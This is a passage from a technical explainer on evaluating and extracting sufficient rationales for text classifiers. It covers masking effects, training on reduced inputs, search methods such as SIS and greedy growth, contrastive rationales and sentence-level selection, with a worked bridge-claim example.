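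The tests covered medical images, medical tables and exam questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered the exam questions with a made-up string replacing some of the words. The correction often reduced the bias more than retraining did. After retraining, Llama's bias was 0.170 on one set of questions and 0.152 on the other.

Using the correction in a verify step is awkward because the correction is trained to produce agreement with the label on the full text, which is exactly what the step tests. The correction can't favour a particular rationale, because it is fitted on random fragments. But a pass now applies to the predictor together with its correction, rather than to the predictor alone. The correction also needs the model's raw scores, which companies that offer a model online may not provide.

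### Training on reduced inputs

The more direct remedy is to train the classifier on reduced inputs as well. Jacovi and Goldberg added random highlights to the training data for this reason. Hase and colleagues used a similar method and measured its effects. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the tokens.

After this training, BERT's accuracy on reduced SNLI inputs was up to 22.9 points higher than before. The choice of replacement method also no longer mattered much. The largest reported difference was 2.2 points, between attention masking and zero vectors with 80 percent of the tokens removed. This experiment did not include plausible text because training with it would have taken too long. On complete texts, accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. It fell from 69.0 to 67.8 percent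 on MultiRC and stayed at 89.7 percent on FEVER.

Madsen and colleagues use a wider range of masking rates. They mask half of the texts in each batch, each at a rate drawn between 0 and 100 percent, and leave the other half complete. RoBERTa lost no accuracy on any of 16 datasets, although it needed up to about twice as many passes through the data. When they masked all the texts in every batch, accuracy fell and training often became unstable.

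They also tested models on completely masked texts, which reveal only their length. A sensible model should do at least as well on these as always picking the most common label would. Models with ordinary training did worse than that, but models trained with masks reached this minimum.

Accuracy alone can't show that an input resembles a model's training data, so Madsen and colleagues added a statistical test. They recorded the values inside the network for masked validation texts, then measured how unusual the values were for each masked test text. Only models trained with masks passed consistently. An ordinary model also passed on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions with a small training set, perhaps because its training was too short to erase what it had learned earlier about the mask symbol. The test can detect inputs that differ from the training data, but passing it doesn't prove that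 they are similar. It also flagged some fully masked texts on which the model's accuracy was fine, which looks like a false alarm.

### Models without a mask symbol

Most current language models were trained to predict the next word and, unlike BERT, were not trained to predict hidden words. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested two versions of Gemma-2b on short film reviews, one that they had fine-tuned on the task and an ordinary instruction-tuned one. They replaced between 10 and 50 percent of the tokens, starting with the most important, and counted an altered text as out-of-distribution if it was less probable than 99 percent of the original sentences. The table gives the percentage of out-of-distribution texts, with ranges over three ways of choosing the tokens.

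| Replacement | Fine-tuned | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 0.3–2.3 | 19.9–81.4 |
| Unknown-word symbol | 0.6–1.8 | 97.3–99.8 |
| Mask symbol | 0.0–0.5 | 93.3–98.5 |
| Attention set to zero | 0.0–0.1 | 62.6–80.9 |
| Text from a trained generator | 0.7–1.3 | 1.4–1.7 |

For the instruction-tuned model, only generated text stayed close to normal. The generator in the last row was a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Pythia. A larger generator, GPT-J, did less well, at 6.4 to 10.9 percent. The low figures for the fine-tuned model are harder to interpret, since Madsen and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning left RoBERTa unable to handle masked text. The two tests measure different things, because a text can be about as probable as usual and still get an unreliable label.

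Generated text can also bias a verify step, which is fair only if the filler favours no label. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained the generator to write text that fits another label, because they wanted to see how few tokens it had to change to flip the prediction. If such a generator filled in the rest of the Fenwell page, it would write evidence against the claim.

### What happens to the scores

Rationales often look worse when the model is familiar with reduced inputs. Hase and colleagues used random search to find good rationales, trying many random selections and keeping the best-scoring one, for models with ordinary training and for models that had also trained on reduced inputs. The table gives the average sufficiency gap and comprehensiveness of the selections, in percentage points.

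| Dataset | Gap, ordinary | Gap, trained on reduced inputs | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, trained on reduced inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| SST-2 | −0.9 | 2.7 | 56.1 | 49.0 |
| FEVER | −1.5 | −1.2 | 32.5 | 18.8 |
| MultiRC | −7.4 | −6.0 | 35.3 | 22.2 |
| BoolQ | −0.6 | −2.5 | 55.8 | 31.6 |

On SNLI, the search found fragments that made the ordinary model slightly more confident than the full sentence pair did. For the model trained on reduced inputs, even the best fragments it found lowered confidence by 15 points. Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find a selection that pushes confidence to 0 or 1. If the model's responses to fragments are partly arbitrary, a search that tries hundreds of them will tend to find some that do this by chance. Hase and colleagues warn against preferring the ordinary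 model because it seems easier to explain.

The sufficiency gap changed a lot on SNLI but hardly at all on FEVER and MultiRC, so good scores on the latter two did not depend on the lack of training. The change on SNLI is a reason to distrust the ordinary model's score there, but it doesn't show which individual rationales were wrong. The comparison also involves two different models, and the second may need more of the text than the first.

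Scores can also improve misleadingly when the full text is unlike the classifier's training data. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained BERT on one set of reviews, tested it on others, and measured normalised sufficiency, where higher is better. A classifier trained on Yelp reviews scored 0.32 on new Yelp reviews when the selector combined attention weights with gradients. On short film reviews from another dataset, the score rose to 0.45, even though the classifier was less accurate there. The score for random words rose more, from 0.23 to 0.41, so the selector's lead shrank from 0.09 to 0.04. Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore recommend judging a selector by how far it beats random words on the same texts.

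### Learning the label from what is missing

Training on reduced inputs can make rationales look better than they are if the selections depend on the label. Carton, Kanoria and Tan compared the accuracy of their ordinary BERT classifier on human rationales alone with that of an adapted one trained on both full texts and human rationales. The adapted model was almost equally accurate whether the unselected text was deleted or replaced with mask symbols. It was much more accurate with rationales than with full texts on MultiRC and E-SNLI, and slightly more accurate on FEVER.

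On E-SNLI, the model's accuracy with rationales was close to 100 percent, and Carton and colleagues suspect *label leakage*. The dataset's instructions for marking words differed depending on the label the annotator chose. Which words are marked therefore reveals something about the label, regardless of their meaning, and a model trained on these rationales can learn to use it. This resembles the codes that jointly trained selectors develop, except that here the dataset's instructions created the pattern.

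Carton and colleagues conclude that the rationales' true sufficiency lies between the two results, because the ordinary model probably understates it and the adapted one may overstate it. For E-SNLI, the two results are too far apart to settle whether the rationales are sufficient. Random selections, like those of Hase and colleagues, avoid this leak.

A gap can still reveal the missing word. English usually puts "not" after an auxiliary verb, so "The bridge did ▢ open before 1950" almost certainly contained a "not". *RORA* (2024), a method for evaluating written explanations, avoids simple masking partly because models trained on masked inputs were able to use such clues in pilot experiments. Deleting the gap in the bridge example would hide the clue, but the remaining sentence, "The bridge did open before 1950", reverses the meaning. *RORA* instead replaces some of the words with generated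 text to make the sentence more natural, which reduces the clues.

### Three strengths of sufficiency

Testing many replacements for the unselected text is stricter than testing one. Bassan and colleagues distinguish three definitions of sufficiency, all of which keep the rationale's original words and give the rest of the input other values z.

- With *baseline sufficiency*, the label stays the same for one fixed z, such as a row of mask symbols.
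- *Probabilistic sufficiency* draws z at random from a chosen distribution, and the label has to stay the same with a probability of at least 1 − δ.
- *Robust sufficiency* requires the label to stay the same for every z within a permitted range.

A verify step that uses mask symbols tests baseline sufficiency. For the other two definitions, suppose we fill each empty position on the Fenwell page with a sentence that adds 0.9 or −0.9 to the total, with equal probability.

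| Rationale | z with nothing added | Label stays "supported" | Lowest possible z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 2 | 1.5 | 69% of the time | −2.1 |
| Sentences 2 and 3 | 3.0 | always | 0.3 |

Selecting only sentence 2 leaves four positions to fill, and the label changes if three or more of the new sentences count against the claim. The label stays the same in 11 of the 16 equally likely combinations, or 69 percent. Sentence 2 is sufficient for the fixed baseline, but it is not robustly sufficient, nor probabilistically sufficient with a δ of 0.05. The pair meets all three definitions. A user who wants to know whether sentence 2 would also have been enough on a different page needs one of the stricter definitions.

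Probabilistic sufficiency depends on the source of the replacements, so random dictionary words, sentences from other pages and a language model's suggestions can give different results. For robust sufficiency, Bassan and colleagues let each input value change by at most a small amount ε. This makes sense for a pixel's brightness, but it is much less clear what a small change to a word would be. They tested robust sufficiency only on images.

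### Training a model to pass its own re-run

Bassan and colleagues build the re-run into training, so each training step has two passes. In the first, the network outputs a label for the full text and a number between 0 and 1 for every token. Tokens with a number of at least 0.5 form the rationale, which the same network receives in the second pass. The training loss has three parts:

loss = L_pred + λ · L_faith + ξ · L_card

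L_pred is the usual penalty for a wrong label in the first pass. L_faith penalises a second-pass output that differs from the first-pass label, even if that label was wrong. L_card is the sum of the token numbers, which keeps the rationale short. λ was set to 1, and ξ was tuned to balance short rationales against rationales that pass verification.

The researchers trained two versions of BERT, one with mask symbols in place of the unselected text in the second pass and one with random words. They then tested each version on both kinds of replacement.

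| Dataset | Replacement in training | Share of text selected | Pass with mask symbols | Pass with random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Mask symbols | 29.0% | 98.1% | 75.7% |
| IMDB | Random words | 49.7% | 77.7% | 95.7% |
| SNLI | Mask symbols | 39.0% | 95.9% | 44.8% |
| SNLI | Random words | 53.7% | 93.1% | 95.4% |

Random words can contradict the rationale, which probably explains why the models trained with them selected more of the text. On IMDB, about 22 percent of these selections failed when mask symbols replaced the unselected text, although that test seems easier. That model was trained without mask symbols. Training with random words lowered accuracy on full texts by 0.87 percent on IMDB and 0.61 percent on SNLI.

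The choice of replacement also affects which selector looks best. On ordinary BERT classifiers, Bassan and colleagues compared SIS with Anchors, a search method that looks for a few words that keep the label the same while the other words vary. On IMDB, both methods' selections passed about 89 percent of the time with random words, even though Anchors had selected about 1 percent of each review and SIS about 23 percent. With mask symbols, SIS passed 97.9 percent of the time and Anchors only 39.6 percent.

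Training takes longer because each step has two passes. On IMDB, training took about 83 minutes for an ordinary classifier, 162 with mask symbols and 359 with random words. Once trained, the network produces a label and a rationale in about a millisecond, while the search methods take 15 to 22 seconds per review.

The same network selects text and then re-reads it, so it could in principle learn to encode the label in its choice of text, as jointly trained selectors and predictors do. L_faith would reward a pattern of gaps that identifies the label as much as it rewards real evidence. Such a code would explain the fall from 95.9 to 44.8 percent on SNLI, because random words hide where the gaps are, but the random words could equally have caused the fall by contradicting the rationale. There is less reason to suspect a code in the version trained with random words, which passed over 93 percent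 of the time on SNLI whether or not the gaps were visible.

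## Choosing among the many rationales that pass

The Fenwell page has five sentences, so it has 32 possible rationales, counting the empty page and the full one. If missing sentences add nothing to the total, 22 of the 32 pass the same-label test. Sixteen of these contain sentence 2, which outweighs anything else on the page, and the other six rely on sentence 3. The verify step would accept any of the 22, so another criterion is needed to choose which one the user gets.

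A rationale is *minimal* if it passes and no smaller part of it does. Only two of the 22 are minimal, and they don't overlap: sentence 2 alone and sentence 3 alone.

Adding text can also turn a pass into a fail. Sentence 3 passes, sentences 3 and 4 together fail, and sentences 3, 4 and 5 pass again with a total of 0.1. A search therefore can't assume that every set of sentences containing a passing rationale will also pass.

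### Exhaustive, backward and greedy search

Exhaustive search runs the predictor on each sentence, then on every pair, and so on until a combination passes. It always finds the shortest rationale, but the number of combinations soon becomes too large to test. When Hase and colleagues searched over words, they could search exhaustively only in texts of about ten tokens or fewer.

In *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021) study language models that predict the next word. They define a rationale as the smallest set of earlier words that leads to the same prediction, and they accept any one of these sets if several are equally small. They point out that finding a smallest set is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

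SIS, short for "sufficient input subsets", is the method of Carter and colleagues. It starts from the full text and works backwards.

1. Run the predictor with each remaining word masked in turn, and remove the word whose loss leaves the confidence highest.
2. Repeat until no words remain, and record the order.
3. Put words back, starting with the last one removed, until the confidence reaches the threshold τ. These words are the first rationale.
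4. Mask that rationale and repeat the search on the rest of the text. Stop when the rest no longer reaches τ.

On the Fenwell page, with whole sentences in place of words and a τ of 0.5, the first round goes as follows.

| Sentence removed | z of what remains | Confidence in "supported" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.961 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.961 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 0.953 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.818 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.378 |

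The search puts sentence 2 back, which brings the classifier's confidence to 0.818 and gives the first rationale. Without sentence 2, the confidence is still 0.525, so a second round runs and returns sentence 3. With both sentences masked, the confidence is 0.198 and the search ends. The user gets both minimal rationales and can see that either alone would have been enough. For one beer review with a positive prediction for aroma, Carter and colleagues found three separate minimal rationales, each a set of words.

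Step 2 continues removing words to the end because the confidence can fall below τ and later recover, for instance after the removal of a word that counted against the label. The method guarantees that removing any single word from a returned rationale makes it insufficient, and that masking the whole collection changes the decision. It doesn't guarantee the shortest rationale, since a rationale might still pass after two words are removed at once. The result also depends on τ. At 0.85, the same search on the Fenwell page returns just one rationale, sentences 2 and 3 together.

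Vafa and colleagues work in the other direction. Their *greedy rationalization* starts with no words, repeatedly adds the word that most raises the probability of the original prediction, and stops once that prediction is the most probable. On the Fenwell page, it tries five sentences, adds sentence 2 and stops, so it never reports sentence 3.

The table compares how many times each method has to run the predictor to find one rationale.

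| Method | Fenwell page | Five words out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 5 | up to 19.9 billion |
| Backward selection | 15 | 45,150 |
| Greedy growth | 5 | 1,490 |

Backward selection takes n(n + 1)/2 runs for a text of n words, but the runs within a step don't depend on each other, so a computer can do many of them at once. Greedy growth requires about mn runs for a rationale of m words, and each run takes little compute because the input is short.

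Greedy growth works poorly when text matters only in combination. In MultiRC, where an answer depends on several sentences, one of them may raise the confidence very little by itself. Carter and colleagues argue that backward selection handles this better because it evaluates each word with all the other remaining words present.

Greedy growth still did well in the experiments of Vafa and colleagues. They gave GPT-2, an early language model, prompts with an irrelevant sentence in the middle, such as a story about landing in Japan that ends by mentioning "the capital". On the 40 prompts where they could run an exhaustive search, greedy rationales averaged 1.2 times the shortest possible length. Adding words in order of attention weights or gradients instead gave rationales 2.6 to 7.4 times the shortest length. Across all the prompts, 43 percent of the greedy rationales included none of the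 irrelevant sentence, compared with at most 13 percent for the other methods. These results may not carry over to an ordinary classifier, because they concern next-word prediction by a model that was also trained on random fragments.

### Random search is hard to beat

Hase and colleagues instead fixed the length of the rationale and looked for the selection with the smallest sufficiency gap. To compare search methods fairly, they allowed each one, including random search, about 1,000 passes through the model per text. They introduced *parallel local search*, which starts ten searches from random selections. Each search repeatedly tries a similar selection it has not yet tested, and moves to it only if the score improves.

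The table gives the average gap in percentage points for BERT models that had trained on reduced inputs. Lower is better.

| Method | SNLI | FEVER | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 27.1 | 0.4 | −5.9 |
| Anchors | 31.0 | 6.4 | 3.3 |
| Random search | 15.4 | −1.2 | −6.0 |
| Parallel local search | 14.2 | −3.7 | −9.8 |

Parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search, though the experiment did not include SIS or greedy growth. LIME, the best of the methods that rank individual words, lost to random search on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Random search probably does well because many selections are good. On the Fenwell page, a random selection passes 69 percent of the time.

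A smaller gap doesn't always mean a better explanation, though. The Fenwell selection with the smallest gap, −0.070, consists of sentences 2, 3 and 5 and omits the only sentence that counts against the claim. The shortest rationale is a different selection from the one that makes the predictor most confident, and the same-label test accepts both.

### Selecting readable phrases

Searches over single words tend to return scattered ones, which people find hard to read. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, build a preference for phrases into the search itself. Their method, MaRC, gives each word a mask value λ between 0 and 1. A value of 1 keeps the word, and a value near 0 mostly replaces it with the padding symbol that fills up short inputs during training. Because the values are continuous, MaRC can use gradients to adjust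 all of them together. It minimises

−L(rationale) + L(complement) + Ω_λ + Ω_σ

where L is the log of the model's probability for the label. The first term rewards a rationale that leads to the label, and the second rewards a complement that doesn't. Ω_λ grows with the square of the average mask value, which keeps the rationale short. The last term produces phrases by making neighbouring words share their values:

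λⱼ = sigmoid(Σᵢ wᵢ · exp(−(i − j)² / σᵢ))

Word i has a weight wᵢ, and σᵢ sets how far this weight spreads to neighbouring words. The term Ω_σ rewards a wide spread, but the method can still draw a sharp boundary if the other terms favour one.

Brinner and Zarrieß tested MaRC on the Movies reviews with an ordinary BERT classifier. MaRC's F1 against the words people marked was 0.473, compared with 0.436 for the best of the older general-purpose methods, a group that includes LIME. On matching whole marked passages, it scored 0.163 against 0.125. Its average sufficiency gap, measured on the correct label, was 0.028. Two simpler methods had smaller gaps. Hiding stretches of text in turn gave 0.022, and adding words in random orders to see how much each one changes the output gave −0.015.

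The most useful result for choosing a rationale comes from switching off Ω_σ, the term that favors readable phrases. The passage score fell from 0.163 to 0.091, and the sufficiency gap worsened slightly, from 0.028 to 0.036, so favoring readable phrases did not reduce sufficiency in this test. MaRC is slow, taking two to three minutes for some texts, and Brinner and Zarrieß did not compare it with SIS, greedy growth or parallel local search. It also doesn't check the label, so a predict-select-verify system would have to turn the mask values into a definite selection and run the predictor on that.

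The same is true of *This Reads Like That*. Fanconi and colleagues cite the predict-select-verify paper for its criticism of jointly trained selectors and describe the design as building up a rationale until it gives the original prediction. Their own selector removes, one at a time, the ten words whose loss most reduces the text's similarity to the stored examples behind the prediction. It then keeps the fewest of these words that account for 75 percent of the total change, rather than stopping when the words give the original prediction.

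On short film reviews, removing the selected words lowered the classifier's confidence by an average of 52.9 percentage points, compared with 19.1 points for a system like the one Lei and colleagues built. The two systems also have different predictors, so this is weak evidence about how the selectors alone compare. To add a verify step, a developer could run the classifier on the selected words and add the next-ranked word whenever the label changed.

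### When the shortest rationale is nonsense

Short rationales are quick to read, which is one reason to prefer the shortest one that passes. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when inputs are shortened as far as possible. Their method, *input reduction*, repeatedly removes the least important word for as long as the model's answer stays the same. Jacovi and Goldberg call this kind of procedure "iterative erasure" and note that it resembles their own.

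One of the models answered questions about a paragraph. Given a passage on Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", it correctly answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. Input reduction cut the question to the word "did", and the model still gave the same answer, with its confidence rising to 0.91.

Such results were typical. The table covers SQuAD (the set of reading questions in this example), the SNLI sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, and VQA (a set of questions about pictures). The search shortened only the question or the second sentence, so the model still had the whole paragraph, first sentence or picture. The scores show how well people answered, in percent. The last column comes from repeating the test after the models had extra training.

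| Task | Average words left | People, full input | People, reduced input | People, reduced input after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.3 | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| SNLI | 1.5 | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| VQA | 2.3 | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

The word count for SNLI covers all its sentence pairs. People choosing between a reduced SQuAD question and random words from the same question preferred the reduced one only 53.7 percent of the time. Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment classification, where the input is a single text.

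They blame overconfidence. Ordinary training rewards a model for confident answers and includes no unanswerable questions. Their extra training taught the models to be uncertain about reduced questions while still answering complete ones. Accuracy on complete questions hardly changed, and the reduced questions became longer and more sensible. The Tesla question, for example, now shrank only to "spend Astor money on?". Training the models to be uncertain about random fragments of the same length did not help. Training a predictor on random highlights, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's design, may not help either, although that predictor learns to give the correct label on fragments rather than to be uncertain.

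Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found the same thing with images in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They applied SIS to classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and kept only 5 percent of each image's pixels. One classifier was right on 92.5 percent of the full images and the same percentage of these remnants, though it had not been trained on remnants. Four people who tried to classify a sample of the remnants were right 19.2 percent of the time. When the same number of pixels was chosen at random, the classifier did no better than guessing. The paper uses *overinterpretation* to mean that a classifier is highly confident because of features that mean nothing to people.

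They argue that these pixels carry real information about the classes, because new classifiers trained from scratch on the remnants alone were right on about 92.5 percent of the remnants of new images. The evidence is weaker than this accuracy suggests, because SIS had chosen the pixels to support the first classifier's predicted label. The pattern of surviving pixels may itself have revealed that label, as can happen when a selector and predictor develop a code. In another of their tests, a second classifier of the same design, trained on full images, was right on only 25.8 percent of the remnants that SIS had made with the first, which supports this suspicion.

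The position of the pixels can also mislead. For one classifier, the pixels SIS kept were clustered along the bottom edge of the images, which might have led a developer to conclude that the classifier relied on that edge. Carter and colleagues traced the cluster to how SIS breaks ties between equally unimportant pixels. A faster version of the search found other pixels that were also sufficient.

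### Whether nonsense discredits the rationale or exposes the model

Carter and colleagues argue that if a model can base its answers on meaningless pixels, a faithful method should return those pixels, and a method biased toward sensible ones may hide the fault. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise regard the experiment by Feng and colleagues as successful debugging.

Some of the cases support them well. One SQuAD question asked where the Broncos had practised for the Super Bowl, and the paragraph gave the practice sites of two teams. Input reduction first removed the word "Broncos". Nobody could then tell which team the question was about, but the model gave the same answer with almost the same confidence. Only one word was missing, so the strangeness of the input is a poor explanation, and the model evidently wasn't using the team's name as it should.

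The word "did" shows that the model is far too confident about a one-word question, which a developer would want to know, but it doesn't show that the model answered the full question because of "did". Feng and colleagues write that their reduced inputs resemble adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a model, more than explanations of the original prediction. Any search through many fragments can find some that preserve the prediction by chance, and a search for the shortest one ends with inputs very unlike the training data.

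Developers can therefore use a nonsensical rationale to look for faults, because it is good evidence of how the model handles fragments. It doesn't reliably explain why the model labelled this text as it did, so someone who wants to dispute a decision needs a rationale chosen by a criterion other than length.

### Contrastive rationales

Jacovi and Goldberg's answer starts from how people explain things to each other. Research in psychology and philosophy suggests that someone who asks "why this?" usually means "why this rather than that?", where "that" is an alternative called the *foil*. For an AG News classifier, the question "why business?" is vague until a foil is added, as in "why business rather than sport?".

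Their procedure builds a rationale around the foil. Let c be the predicted label and ĉ the foil.

1. The user chooses ĉ and selects a passage h that seems to support it.
2. The predictor runs on h alone. If it doesn't output ĉ, the user learns that the predictor doesn't treat h as evidence for ĉ, and the procedure ends.
3. If it does output ĉ, a search looks for the smallest addition h_Δ that brings the predictor back to c.

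The result is the *contrastive rationale* h_c:

h_c = the shortest h + h_Δ with |h_Δ| > 0 and mₚ((h + h_Δ) ⊙ x) = c

The paper's step-by-step version of the manual procedure starts the search if the output on h is *not* the foil, which contradicts the definition and appears to be a misprint.

On the Fenwell page, this settles the tie between sentences 2 and 3. Suppose a user thinks the answer should be "refuted" because the deck dates from 1962, and selects sentence 4. The predictor outputs "refuted" for that sentence, with a total of −1.6. Adding sentence 3 raises the total only to −0.1, which is still "refuted". Adding sentence 2 raises it to 0.4, which changes the label back to "supported". No other single sentence changes the label. The contrastive rationale is sentences 2 and 4, and the user learns that the predictor counts the new deck against the claim but gives more weight to the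 cars in 1936.

An ordinary accepted rationale, such as sentence 2 alone, would not have answered the user's objection. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a user can decide which complaint to make from the outcome. If the predictor fails to output the foil for h, the complaint is that it misread the passage. Otherwise the complaint has to be about the weight of h_Δ. A predictor's default label can make these two cases hard to tell apart. The Fenwell predictor outputs "refuted" even for an empty page, so a user should check for a default label before treating "refuted" as a response to the passage.

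### The Siemens story

The paper's fullest example is an AG News story titled "Siemens Says Cellphone Flaw May Hurt Users and Its Profit". The body reports that a software fault can make the company's newest phones emit a piercing ring and might reduce the earnings of its handset division. The correct label is "Business", but BERT predicted "Sci/Tech".

The foil in this case is "Business", the correct label, which BERT gave when it received the body without the title. Adding any one of "Siemens", "Cell" (the first part of "Cellphone") or "Users" from the title to the body was enough to change the answer to "Sci/Tech".

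A developer learns from this that BERT could classify the story correctly from its body and that the title caused the error. An ordinary passing rationale would only have been one of possibly many pieces of the story that lead to "Sci/Tech". But the result is still not unique, since any one of three words reverses the label. The body already contains "Siemens", so one more mention was enough. This suggests that BERT was nearly undecided about the body, and that the three words matter less than they seem to.

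In this example, a program rather than a person chose the starting passage. It tries each possible foil and can take as h the longest selection that leads the predictor to that foil. This saves effort, but when there are only two labels and h can be any selection, every selection longer than h must give the original label, so any addition to h will appear decisive.

On the Fenwell page, one of the two longest selections that lead to "refuted" is sentences 1, 3 and 4. Adding sentence 5 brings the total to 0.1 and changes the label back to "supported", so the remark about the ferry appears to decide whether the bridge opened before 1950. With several labels, or with h limited to an unbroken passage like the Siemens body, some additions may not have this effect, but h will still tend to lie close to the border between two labels.

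A passage chosen by a person is often shorter and further from that border. Only an addition of more than 1.6 can overturn sentence 4 alone, so only sentence 2 succeeds. Jacovi and Goldberg also consider the manual procedure more informative. It requires the user to have a foil and a passage in mind already, which suits someone disputing a decision better than someone asking the system for advice.

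## Whole sentences as the unit of selection

Selecting whole sentences avoids rationales like "did", which a search over words can return, and leaves far fewer candidates to test. A page with 300 words in 12 sentences has 66 pairs of sentences and 4,096 combinations of sentences in all, compared with 2³⁰⁰ combinations of words. Sentences are also grammatical, so they resemble the predictor's training data more than scattered words do, though one sentence is still much shorter than a page.

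A sentence can lose part of its meaning when read alone, because sentences often refer to each other. Sentence 2 of the Fenwell page is "The first cars drove over it in the summer of 1936", and only the sentence before it identifies "it" as the bridge. The predictor also receives the claim, which names the Fenwell Bridge, so it will probably take "it" to mean that bridge. The predictor would probably do the same even if the previous sentence were about a different bridge, and sentence 2 would then wrongly pass verification.

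A marked sentence also doesn't show which of its words mattered. The predictor may have used "1936", or it may have used only "cars" and "drove".

### Scoring every sentence separately

Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, built a classifier that takes each prediction from a single sentence and needs no gold rationales in training. Let q be the query, which is the claim in FEVER and the question with a proposed answer in MultiRC. For a document with sentences s₁ to sₙ, the model receives n + 1 separate inputs:

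(q, ∅), (q, s₁), (q, s₂), …, (q, sₙ)

The first contains the query alone, because a model can solve some items without the document. BERT processes each input by itself and gives every label y a raw score gᵢ(y). The highest of these scores is the input's confidence cᵢ, and the confidences determine how much each input counts in training:

cᵢ = max over y of gᵢ(y)

wᵢ = exp(cᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ / T)

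loss = Σᵢ wᵢ · lᵢ

Here lᵢ is the usual penalty for a wrong label on input i. T is a setting called the temperature, and a lower T concentrates the weight on the most confident inputs. If the loss used the raw confidences instead of the weights, training could drive it towards minus infinity by making every confidence hugely negative. The weights always add up to 1, so they can't all shrink at once, and the loss is lowest when the weight falls on inputs that lead to the correct label.

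To make a prediction, the model picks the input r with the highest confidence and outputs the label with the highest score on it:

r = argmaxᵢ wᵢ, ŷ = argmax over y of gᵣ(y)

For example, suppose the Fenwell predictor gives "supported" a raw score of z/2 and "refuted" a raw score of −z/2, where z is its total. These scores produce the same probabilities as before. With T at 1 and "supported" as the correct label, the loss is as follows.

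| Input | Label alone | Confidence c | Weight w | Penalty l | w · l |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | refuted | 0.25 | 0.132 | 0.974 | 0.129 |
| Sentence 1 | refuted | 0.25 | 0.132 | 0.974 | 0.129 |
| Sentence 2 | supported | 0.75 | 0.218 | 0.201 | 0.044 |
| Sentence 3 | supported | 0.50 | 0.170 | 0.313 | 0.053 |
| Sentence 4 | refuted | 0.80 | 0.229 | 1.784 | 0.408 |
| Sentence 5 | refuted | 0.15 | 0.120 | 0.854 | 0.102 |

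The loss adds up to 0.865, and nearly half of it comes from sentence 4, about the new deck. This sentence has the highest confidence, so the model would output "refuted", although the same predictor outputs "supported" for the full page. Training can fix this by making the model less confident about sentence 4, for example by lowering both of the sentence's raw scores by the same amount, which doesn't change the label. But training can also reduce the loss by teaching the model that a sentence about a new deck means "supported", which would cause errors on other pages.

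This design is a form of select-predict rather than predict-select-verify, because the chosen sentence decides the answer and there is no earlier prediction from the full text to verify. It avoids the hidden decision, though, because the model scores each sentence without receiving the others, so it can't choose one sentence to pass on what it found in another. Comparing its accuracy with that of a classifier that receives the full text indicates how far single sentences are enough for a task.

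### Accuracy with one sentence

The table gives the results on the ERASER versions of the three datasets, in percent. The last two rows show how often the chosen sentence belonged to a gold rationale. The figures for Glockner and colleagues' models and for full-text BERT are averages over three training runs.

| | FEVER | MultiRC | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, always the most common label | 49.6 | 57.2 | 50.0 |
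| Accuracy, BERT with the full text | 90.2 | 67.7 | 90.1 |
| Accuracy, one sentence | 90.1 | 66.8 | 60.6 |
| Accuracy, one sentence, gold rationales in training | 90.7 | 69.1 | 85.8 |
| Gold sentence chosen | 80.0 | 34.6 | 50.1 |
| Gold sentence chosen, gold rationales in training | 92.3 | 74.3 | 86.9 |

The version with gold rationales adds a loss that raises the model's confidence on marked sentences and lowers it on the others. For a marked sentence, this loss uses the score of the correct label, so that the model doesn't become more confident in a wrong one. DeYoung and colleagues had trained a pipeline in which one BERT model learns from gold rationales to choose a sentence and another predicts the label from it. Its accuracy was 87.8 percent on FEVER and 65.0 percent on MultiRC, both lower than that of the model without gold rationales.

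The FEVER result is unsurprising because one sentence is enough for almost 99 percent of the training items. Some claims have several such sentences. For "Joan Crawford has had four marriages", annotators accepted both "Crawford married four times" and the next sentence, which describes how her first three marriages and her last one ended.

The MultiRC average includes one failed run. Two of the three runs reached 69.9 and 69.0 percent accuracy, and about half of the sentences they selected were in the gold rationale. The third reached 61.3 percent and never selected a gold sentence. The runs differed only in their random seed, so a developer without gold rationales would have had only the lower accuracy to suggest that something was wrong.

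Labels alone can also teach a language model to find better evidence. Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on recorded answers to questions about contracts. Its accuracy rose from 0.747 to 0.896, and the F1 of its cited passages against human annotations rose from 0.493 to 0.564. However, more accurate models did not always cite better evidence. GPT-5.2 was more accurate than Qwen3.5-9B before this training, at 0.808, but had the same evidence F1 of 0.493.

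### Reviews that argue both ways

On Movies, the model without gold rationales did little better than guessing. Glockner and colleagues attribute this partly to the training reviews being few and long, but mainly to film reviews often containing both praise and criticism. A FEVER page usually contains evidence either for a claim or against it, not both.

In one negative review, four consecutive sentences praise the actors and a subplot before the next begins "but the film ultimately fails". A reader given only one of those four sentences couldn't tell that the review was negative. During training, the model has to either label them negative or become less confident that praise indicates a positive review, and both make it worse at recognising positive reviews. On the validation set, it correctly classified 93 percent of the negative reviews but only 32 percent of the positive ones, although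 the training data had equal numbers of each.

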